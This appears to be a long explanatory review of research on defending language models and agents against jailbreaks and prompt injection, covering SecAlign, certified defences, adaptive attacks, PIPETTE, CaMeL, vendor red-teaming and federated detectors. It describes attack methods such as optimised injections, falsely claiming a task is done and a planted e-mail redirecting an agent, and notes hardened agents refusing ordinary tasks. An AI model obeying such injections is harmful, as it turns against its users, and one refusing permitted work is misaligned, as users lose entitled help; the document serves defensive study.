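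$$\min_\theta\; a\cdot\max\!\big(0,\cos(h_\theta(x_{\text{bad}}),h_0(x_{\text{bad}}))\big)+b\cdot\lVert h_\theta(x_{\text{ok}})-h_0(x_{\text{ok}})\rVert.$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. On harmful text $x_{\text{bad}}$, the first term turns the model's state away from the one that used to produce the harmful answer, so the model stops partway or writes nonsense. On ordinary text $x_{\text{ok}}$, the second term keeps the state where it was, which is meant to preserve the model's usefulness. The weights $a$ and $b$ balance the two terms. Training requires running both the model and the frozen copy but doesn't require searching for attacks, so it takes about as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

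The idea is attractive because there are far more ways to phrase a harmful request than kinds of harmful answer. But the training covers only a sample of harmful text, and an attacker can look for internal states outside that sample that produce the same content. This may be how the reinforcement-learning attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The explanation is a guess, because Nasr and colleagues did not examine the model's internal states.

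### Separating instructions from data

One cause of prompt injection is that a model receives its instructions and the document it is working on as one stream of text. StruQ and SecAlign separate the two with special reserved markers, and a program removes any copies of these markers from the document so that an attacker cannot forge them. The model must then learn to follow only instructions on the trusted side.

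To make SecAlign's training examples, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues take a task from a public dataset, such as writing a program that checks for prime numbers. They then add to the task's data an unrelated question from another example, such as whether dinosaurs exist. The correct answer $y_w$ is the program, and the wrong answer $y_l$ is the one about dinosaurs. Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything. In 10% of the examples, the injected text is also written as if the model had already finished the original task.

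StruQ trains only on the correct answer. For an input $x$ that contains an injection, its loss is

$$L_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x).$$

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues argue that this is too weak. If an image classifier has only two possible answers, making the right one more likely always makes the wrong one less likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can give about $10^{470}$ different 100-token answers, so making the right one more likely does not necessarily make a particular wrong one much less likely.

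SecAlign therefore uses preference training, which developers normally use to teach a model which of two answers people prefer:

$$L_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

Here $g(y)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained minus its log-probability under a frozen copy, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SecAlign sets $\beta$ to 0.1. The two models start out identical, so both values of $g$ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training leaves the right answer's log-probability unchanged and lowers the wrong answer's by 30, the input to $\sigma$ becomes 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the loss falls to 0.05. In an experiment with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of wrong answers was about −140 after StruQ and −300 after SecAlign.

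Training ran on four A100 graphics processors and used LoRA to adjust fewer than 0.5% of the weights. The table compares the two methods on 208 tasks, under the strongest of three optimised attacks.

| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign also reduced the success of handwritten injections from over 50% to zero. GPT-4 Turbo judged both models no less helpful on ordinary requests after SecAlign, whereas StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 percentage points. Even *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences, reports that SecAlign stops almost all injections that GCG generates.

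Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that SecAlign "generalizes well against unknown and yet-to-come attacks". Later tests contradict this. Nasr and colleagues attacked Meta SecAlign, an improved version with 70 billion weights, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The search program succeeded 96% of the time. The 8% and the 96% come from different models and tasks, so they do not measure a single drop in security. But the optimised attacks in the original tests were general methods not designed for SecAlign, and resisting them turned out to be weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who could experiment. Many of the successful attacks on StruQ and similar defences were written to look like instructions from the system itself, although the models had been trained not to follow instructions on the data side of the boundary.

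### What a certificate would guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed. Like differential privacy, it holds against methods that nobody has invented yet.

Erase-and-check is a simple way to obtain a guarantee against jailbreaks. Suppose an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The defender runs a filter on the full text, then again after removing the last token, the last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter flags that version as harmful, the defender blocks the attack regardless of which tokens were added.

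The proof is sound but covers little. If the attacker can insert 20 extra tokens anywhere in a text, bringing it to 120 tokens, the defender has to check about $3\times10^{22}$ versions. Checking more versions also causes false alarms, since the harmless question "How do I shoot a dog portrait?" looks harmful without its last word. The guarantee also depends on the filter recognising the harmful request without the added tokens.

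Smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy shows a random 10% of the words and hides the rest, and a classifier decides whether each copy is harmful. An attacker who replaces $k$ words can influence only the copies that show at least one of them, which is a share of

$$1-0.9^{k}.$$

Changing any three words alters 27% of the copies, so if at least 78% of the copies of the original text are classified as harmful, a majority still will be after the change. Changing seven words alters 52% of the copies, so no certificate is possible even if the original vote was unanimous. The classifier also has to work with nine-tenths of the text missing.

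Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents a related defence called SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's answers. It relies on the fragility of attacks such as GCG, whose strings of odd tokens tend to stop working when a few characters change. If the changes disable an attack in 80% of copies, a majority vote over 11 copies stops it 98.8% of the time but takes 11 times as much computation. Any guarantee therefore depends on how fragile the attack is. The same thesis presents PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the whole request in fluent language, which a reader can still understand after the characters are changed.

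All these certificates cover only texts within a limited distance of an original text. But a person can write a jailbreak from scratch, and an injection can be of any length. A useful certificate would have to cover every text with the same harmful purpose, and nobody knows how to define that set precisely enough for a proof.

### Whether the test is fair

A developer could reasonably object that no defence survives an attacker with unlimited resources. Real attackers have limited time, may not know which defence they face, and risk losing their accounts. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues similarly note that their own tests gave the attacker full access to the model's weights, which real attackers usually lack.

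Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, and that how hard each is to break is a separate question. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence can't pass a test just because the attacker didn't know how it worked. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they don't count a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day.

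A stronger answer is that, by their own figures, most of the attacks were far from unlimited. When the search program succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Its progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Many participants in the competition also succeeded with limited information about the system. The objection is stronger for the filter results, because the program could see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker normally cannot.

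### Making attacks more expensive

A defence that attackers can eventually beat may still be worth having if it takes enough effort to beat. The search program typically needed 14 queries to break Llama 3.3 and 37 to break Meta SecAlign, which is the same model after additional training. Adding PIGuard to Meta SecAlign raised the number of queries to 93 and lowered the attack success rate to 64%, but the combined system completed only 38% of ordinary tasks.

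How much this helps depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose a defence lowers $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 5% to 0.5%. An attacker who loses their account after 20 attempts then has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of 64%. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is 99% despite the defence. Making attacks harder therefore works best alongside monitoring that limits the number of attempts.

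Monitoring helps more against jailbreaks than against prompt injection, because someone attempting a jailbreak has to send every attempt to the provider. An attacker planning an injection can practise on their own account with harmless actions, then place the finished text on a web page. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 1% of them, it has 100 victims, none of whom did anything suspicious.

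Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. He sees value in OpenAI's plan to monitor all its users for new attack patterns, which could shorten how long a successful attack keeps working. For agents, he prefers Meta's proposed rule that they should not work without supervision if they read untrusted text, have access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change things or send messages. An agent with only two of these properties can do less damage if an injection succeeds.

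Classifiers built for a narrow purpose offer the best evidence that defences can make attacks substantially harder. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen the prompts sent to its Claude models and the models' answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. In Anthropic's own tests on 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, published in early 2025, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 24%.

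Those 10,000 attempts were a fixed set, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues distrust. Anthropic also invited the public to attack a demonstration version with eight levels. Participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four passed all eight levels. Beating the system took far more effort than the dozens of queries that broke the filters in the 2025 study. This is probably partly because detailed weapons instructions are easier to recognise than an instruction to send an e-mail, which is harmful only in some contexts.

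### Newer models and the choice of judge

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. Openly available language models without safety training carried out the attacks. A panel of five models from different companies judged the answers, and Franco counted an attack as successful if at least four of them found the answer harmful.

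Franco attacked all three models with both a tree search, which revises prompts in response to the model's answers, and a persuasion attack, which reframes the request once without feedback.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive reframing | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request or splitting it into pieces, worked in at most 0.2% of attempts on the two models tested against them. This fits the finding of Nasr and colleagues that fixed attacks reveal little about a model's weaknesses. But Franco's much lower overall success rates do not show that the newer models would withstand the adaptive attackers Nasr and colleagues used, because Franco's tree search was only three levels deep, which is small next to the 800 queries of the 2025 search program,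 and no humans took part. On the other hand, real deployments may have further filters and monitoring that Franco did not model.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, but Franco attacked it with a newer language model than the one used against the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised the success of both attack methods about equally, and writes that the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under tree search disappears when empty replies are excluded. Franco's table shows that the gap shrinks but remains, at 9.7% against 12.1%. The difference under persuasion, 0.7% against 9.5%, is much harder to attribute to the attacker alone.

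Empty replies explain part of Fable 5's good result. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56% of the attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Franco treats an empty reply as a refusal by the model, although a separate filter could also produce it. Either way, the attacker gets no harmful content, but a model that refuses more may also refuse more legitimate requests, which the study did not measure.

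The results also depend on how many judges have to agree.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least two | 9.9% | 4.1% | 9.8% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule. Opus 4.8 does worst under the two most lenient rules, and Fable 5.1 does worst under the others. If all five judges must agree that an answer is harmful, one judge can overrule the other four. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated as harmful only 20% of the answers it saw, while the other four judges rated between 58% and 67% as harmful. The panel received only answers that an automatic scorer had flagged, so it could not catch harmful answers that the scorer missed.

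A poor judge can make models with similar robustness look very different. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven small open models with 250 prompts each. A program that searched the answers for standard refusal phrases gave attack success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 and 40.8% for Llama 3.1. When a language model judged the content instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. The results differed partly because the program recognised "I can't" only with a straight apostrophe. At least 49 of the 102 answers it counted as successes against Llama 3.1 were refusals with curly apostrophes.

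The second judge also has problems. It rated 62% of the answers to disguised requests as at least partly harmful but only 7% as fully harmful, and a preliminary human check found much less harm than the judge did. Niloy and Rahaman therefore describe their main result as provisional. They also used the flawed phrase-matching program to test a prompting defence, a reminder to refuse harmful requests. They found that the reminder reduced attack success on a Mistral model from 50% to 10%, or from ten to two of 20 fixed prompts.

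## Training AI agents on automatically found prompt injections

StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, were trained on injections prepared in advance. A developer can instead train a second model to hijack the agent, then retrain the agent on the attacks that work. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that collecting more attacks often did not make the agent safer, apparently because many of the attacks were the same trick in different words. Their method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking model for finding new tricks.

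### The attacker and the agent

AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used, has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, a Slack workspace, travel booking and banking. After each attack, a program checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the task the attacker planted. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adapted the benchmark as *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

The attacker starts as a copy of the agent's own model. Given a goal, such as a transfer to the attacker's account, it writes a group of candidate injections, and the agent runs on each of them. A candidate earns $r=1$ if the agent carries out the planted task and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each candidate with its group:

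$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of six candidates succeed, the mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so each success scores +1.41 and each failure −0.71. The program makes the attacker more likely to write texts like the two successes and less likely to write texts like the others.

The developer keeps every successful injection from the training run and retrains the agent in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the agent learns to copy the actions it took when the same task contained no injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task and receives a reward only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the injected one.

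### More attacks, weaker defence

He and colleagues first compared two existing attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) had introduced RL-Hammer. They ran both tools against Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, on 560 tasks from a separate benchmark, AgentDyn. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks, with at least one on 68.75% of the tasks. RL-Hammer produced 4,282, with at least one on 33.39%.

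The researchers then tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers between messages in a chat. TAP and a genetic search rewrite an injection up to about 250 times per task. The table shows the number of tasks in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
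|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of four cases, but only in the first case was the difference more than two tasks. If the two agents were equally robust, even a gap of 19 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten, according to a simple test that treats the results as independent. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that they make it worse.

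The 40 tasks are also unusually hard, because He and colleagues chose ones where fixed attacks had already worked against unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on an average task.

Retraining also made the agents worse at ordinary work. Llama 3.1 completed 40% of AgentDojo's tasks before retraining, 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning and 15% to 16% after supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest the agents learned to give up whenever a document contained anything that sounded like an order.

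### Rewordings and techniques

The attacker's reward depends only on success, so once the attacker finds that the agent obeys text claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn the full reward by making the same claim in every task. Both tools try to prevent this with extra rewards or adjustments for variety, but these target the wording. Wen and colleagues found that their attacker could satisfy such a reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

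To measure variety of technique, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. The program then looked for 32 basic techniques, the columns of $D$, from which it could rebuild all the descriptions:

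$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1.$$

$\Gamma$ contains the weight of each technique in each description. The second term penalises combining many techniques, so each description uses only a few. One technique that emerged is falsely claiming that the task is complete. Another is presenting the attacker's goal as an item on an existing to-do list.

For a new injection, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the known techniques explain it, and the program rescales the rating to a score between 0 and 1. On Qwen3-4B, the score for how well RL-Hammer's techniques explained the ChatInject attacks levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first 50 training steps. This fits the idea that both tools soon ran out of new techniques, but nobody has compared the rating model's judgements with people's. He and colleagues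 also don't claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE adds a bonus to the attacker's reward,

$$r_{\text{new}}=r\,(1-E),$$

where $E$ is the explanation score. A failed attack gets no bonus, so the attacker can't earn one by writing novel nonsense. Suppose that two of six candidates succeed, one with a familiar trick ($E=1$) and the other with a mostly new one ($E=0.25$). The bonuses are 0 and 0.75. PIPETTE compares each kind of reward with the group separately and gives the bonus half the weight of success. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the familiar attack scores 1.41 − 0.22 = 1.19 and the new one 1.41 + 1.12 = 2.53.

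Every 25 steps, the program adds newly found techniques to its list, so they no longer count as new or earn the bonus. It also keeps the old ones, because otherwise the attacker could alternate between two tricks and collect the bonus each time.

With this attacker, the explanation score for ChatInject rose to about 0.60. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the new attacker's attacks, Qwen3-4B was hijacked on 8 tasks, compared with 19 after training on PISmith's. With supervised fine-tuning on the new attacker's attacks, it was hijacked on 1. The new attacker had also broken the most tasks (70.54%) and collected the most attacks (8,299). The size of its collection may explain part of its advantage over RL-Hammer, but is unlikely to explain its advantage over PISmith, whose collection was nearly as large.

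### Checking each action against the request

PIPETTE also requires the agent to write down, before each action, whether the latest material contains any instruction and whether its planned action serves the user's request. The agent may take an address or an amount from a document, but not a new goal. During training, a language model judges whether the agent made both checks.

A single reward at the end of a task can't show the agent where it went wrong. An agent that ignores the injection but stops early gets 0, the same as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token $y_j$ the agent writes. During training the developer knows where the injection is, so the program can ask how likely the same model would be to write that token under two opposite hints:

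$$s_j=\ln\frac{p(y_j\mid\text{hint to ignore the injection})}{p(y_j\mid\text{hint to follow it})}.$$

If the agent is about to name the payment tool, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.60, which gives a score of −3.4. If it is about to open the invoice the user asked for, they might be 0.50 and 0.10, which gives +1.6. The program adds a limited share of this score to the reward, which discourages the wrong step without discouraging the whole attempt. The hints are used only during training.

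In a test on Qwen3-4B, training on the collected attacks provided most of the protection. Ordinary reinforcement learning on them cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.19% to 3.57%, and adding the written checks and token scores cut it to 1.43%. The larger effect of these two additions was on usefulness, as they raised the rate at which the agent completed the user's task under attack from 45.48% to 58.10%.

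### What the hardened agents withstood

Five standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded on average 0.48% of the time against the hardened Qwen3-4B and 0.43% against Llama 3.1. The rate was also 0.48% for Qwen3.6, which has 27 billion weights, but 2.24% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. After hardening, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks (63 tasks), up from 61.86% (60 tasks), so hardening does not seem to have hurt its ordinary performance. The written checks added at most 0.62 seconds per task on average.

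He and colleagues ran the two searches against the complete method on three models, not including Qwen3-4B. The genetic search was the stronger of the two in every case.

| Model | No added defence | Earlier training defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 92.5% | Not tested | 10% |

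The highest rate for PIPETTE, 10%, is four of 40 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate on similar tasks could be between about 3% and 24%.

The larger problem is that the attackers in the tests were weaker than the one He and colleagues assume. That attacker knows the defence, but they ran both search programs with the programs' public prompts and gave them no information about PIPETTE. The model that wrote the injections had only 4 billion weights. Against Meta SecAlign, the genetic search succeeded in 12.5% of tasks, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% against a larger version of Meta SecAlign on other tasks. An attacker who knew about the written checks could try to make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the user's request. PIPETTE has passed a harder test than most earlier defences did when their inventors tested them, but it has not yet been tested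 against the kind of attack that broke those defences.

The attacker and agent also went through the loop only once. Hardening may create weaknesses the original agent lacked, and only a second round of attacks would find them. He and colleagues left a second round to later work, partly because a new attacker might succeed too rarely to learn anything.

### How Google and OpenAI train their agents

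Developers of commercial agents use the same loop with far more computing power. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google continuously attacks its Gemini models and trains them on the results. The attacker wants the agent to send private data to an outsider but doesn't know the data or the exact request in advance. It therefore uses invented conversations to optimise one text that is meant to work on many real users. Google tests the text on data the attacker didn't use to optimise it.

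Shi and colleagues report that training on attacks need not make a model worse at other work if developers take enough care, which agrees with PIPETTE's results. They also warn that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer, because it may follow an attacker's instructions more competently. This is consistent with the table above, where the weakest model was the hardest to hijack before any defence. But the more capable model was harder to attack in another study, summarised by the security company Promptfoo, in which TAP succeeded in 45.2% of AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3-4B and in under 5% on GPT-5.

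OpenAI uses a trained attacker model to find prompt injections that work against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the text before submitting it. In one case, it planted an e-mail that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks but did not publish attack success rates from before or after the retraining. It wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

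OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that trained alongside the models it attacked. Once those models learn to resist a trick, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another. This may achieve the same thing as PIPETTE's list of techniques, but OpenAI does not report how many techniques its attacker used. Google does not report a number either, although its Gemini 4 attacker earns rewards for new techniques, according to *AutoPI* (2026). *AutoPI* also notes that the field has no shared list of techniques for comparing attackers.

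GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of unfamiliar scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Nasr and colleagues found the opposite, with human participants beating their search program, though OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side made. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against the new model. Because GPT-Red was used for both training and testing, this figure mostly shows how well the model learned to resist GPT-Red, and much less about how it would handle a different attacker.

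### Success rates for deployed agents

The figures developers report depend heavily on the number of attempts and the agent's task. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude models, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and TechFeed. The tests differ, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
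|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, test by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but fail even after many attempts in others. The single-attempt average doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal to a company whose agent works in one of the more vulnerable scenarios.

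Filters around the model also help. Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones, which means about one indirect injection in 35 still worked.

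These are the developers' own numbers, and outsiders sometimes get very different ones. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, of an automatic mode in its programming agent, Claude Code. No attack succeeded in 720 runs, ten for each of 72 scenarios. Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, then designed an attack for that mode and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. Both results can be right, because the commissioned test covered 72 known scenarios and Rehberger used a new one.

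Gray Swan began publishing independent comparisons of AI models' safety in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Methods such as PIPETTE may therefore matter most for open models, which users often run without a large developer's filters and monitoring.

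### Limiting what a misled agent can do

CaMeL, a design that He and colleagues compared with PIPETTE, plans the agent's actions before reading any untrusted text, so it doesn't need to recognise attacks. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents but has no access to tools. If the user asks for a summary of today's e-mails, the program fetches them, passes them to the second model to summarise and shows the result.

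| Model and defence | Standard attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Qwen3-4B, CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |
| Llama 3.1, none | 13.48% | 33.05% | 40.21% |
| Llama 3.1, CaMeL | 1.33% | 27.95% | 41.24% |
| Llama 3.1, PIPETTE | 0.43% | 39.05% | 41.24% |

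PIPETTE scores better than CaMeL on both protection and usefulness, but the comparison favours PIPETTE. Trained models do best against standard attacks, and He and colleagues did not run their search programs against CaMeL, where rewriting the injection should help the attacker much less. Small models may also write poor plans, so CaMeL could lose less usefulness with a stronger model. It is unclear why any attacks got past CaMeL, but they may have succeeded when it wrote a new plan after the first one failed to run.

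CaMeL is less useful when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. A plan written in advance can cover "Pay the invoice in this file" but not "Do what Anna asks in her e-mail", because the instructions for the second task are in the untrusted text. Even with CaMeL, an injection could make the second model return a false summary, which the user might then act on.

Browser agents mostly do open-ended tasks, so developers put looser limits on them. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions. It also has the agent ask for confirmation before buying something or sending an e-mail. If the agent is logged out of a bank's site, an injection that fools it can't make it move money from the user's account. Confirmation is weaker protection because it depends on a person reading the request carefully each time.

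## A prompt-injection detector trained by federated learning

An organisation that runs a chatbot or an agent sees only the prompt injections aimed at its own system. Pooling records of these attacks would help everyone build better filters, but the records also contain users' ordinary prompts, which may be private. In *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, Jayathilaka (2025) trained a shared filter by federated learning so that each organisation keeps its own prompts. The language model behind the filter stays unchanged.

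### Three clients and 509 prompts

Jayathilaka labelled 509 prompts as ordinary or malicious, partly by hand and partly by rule. A ready-made model called MiniLM converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The filter itself is logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b).$$

Here $x$ is the embedding, $p$ is the estimated probability that the prompt is malicious, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the 384 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$.

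Three simulated clients held 203, 101 and 103 training prompts. In each of ten rounds, they trained the filter on their own prompts and a server averaged the results. The other 102 prompts, half of them malicious, were the test set. The federated filter classified all 102 correctly, and so did a filter trained centrally on all the training prompts.

Jayathilaka concludes that federation need not make detection worse. But a test on which both filters score 100% is too easy to reveal a difference between them. The paper also doesn't compare the federated filter with filters that each client trained alone, so it is unclear whether the clients gained anything by working together. The test included only 51 attacks, so the filter could still miss up to about 6% of similar attacks. Jayathilaka acknowledges that the perfect scores reflect a small, controlled dataset.

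The proportion of malicious prompts varied between clients, which should make averaging harder. About 90% of the first client's prompts were ordinary, and about 90% of the third client's were malicious. The paper describes the second client's prompts as half malicious in one place and 90% malicious in another. If the whole collection was balanced, like the test set, the 90% figure is correct.

### Attacks the study left untested

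The study did not test adaptive attacks, malicious clients or leakage from the updates, and it used neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy. Jayathilaka leaves all of these to future work.

Adaptive attackers have already bypassed much larger filters, and federated learning could make such attacks easier. Every client receives the finished filter, so a dishonest client can privately test as many injections as it likes and see the exact score for each. Outsiders attacking a commercial filter usually have neither advantage.

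A malicious client could also damage the filter. The server counts the three clients equally and does not limit the size of the weights they send, so a client that multiplies its weights by 100 would influence the result far more than the other two. A more careful client could label the attack it is planning as harmless.

Leakage is easy to work out for a model this simple. For a single prompt with the correct label $y$, which is 1 for malicious and 0 for ordinary, the gradients are

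$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=(p-y)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=p-y.$$

Suppose the embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the prompt is malicious and the filter gives it a probability of 0.5. The gradient is then (−0.3, −0.4) for the weights and −0.5 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second gives the embedding. The embedding does little to disguise the prompt, since earlier research turned sentence embeddings back into almost the original text (cited in Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*).

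Jayathilaka's clients were probably safe from exact reconstruction, because each trained on more than 100 prompts and the server received a mixture. A client that sent an update after every newly recorded attack would not have this protection.

### A shared detector for groups of agents

Yu and colleagues built a more capable detector, FGLGuard, for groups of agents that send one another messages. An injection that takes over one agent can spread to the others through these messages. FGLGuard treats the group as a network and gives each agent a risk score based on its own recent messages and those of its neighbours. It blocks an agent's answer if that agent, or any agent that sends it messages, scores above a threshold. The blocked agent gets one chance to rewrite its answer.

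Four simulated operators trained the detector on records of their own agents. The table shows how often the detector scores a randomly chosen unsafe run above a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Test set | Operators training alone | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.726 |
| R-Judge | 0.762 | 0.810 | 0.895 |
| AgentDojo | 0.584 | 0.676 | 0.680 |

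Federation had a clear benefit over operators training alone, a comparison that Jayathilaka's study lacks. It is less clear that federation is better than pooling the data. The detector trained on pooled data was an older design, G-Safeguard, which may explain part of the difference. When Yu and colleagues trained both versions on the same mixture of four kinds of data, their scores were within 0.03 of each other.

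In a live test on AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 40.1% without a detector, 31.7% on average with detectors that operators had trained alone, and 23.0% with the federated detector. The agents also completed more ordinary tasks with the federated detector, 65.0% compared with 57.5%. A detector that blocks or rewrites answers would not normally increase task completion, so the increase may be due to chance. The test used only one type of fixed injection.

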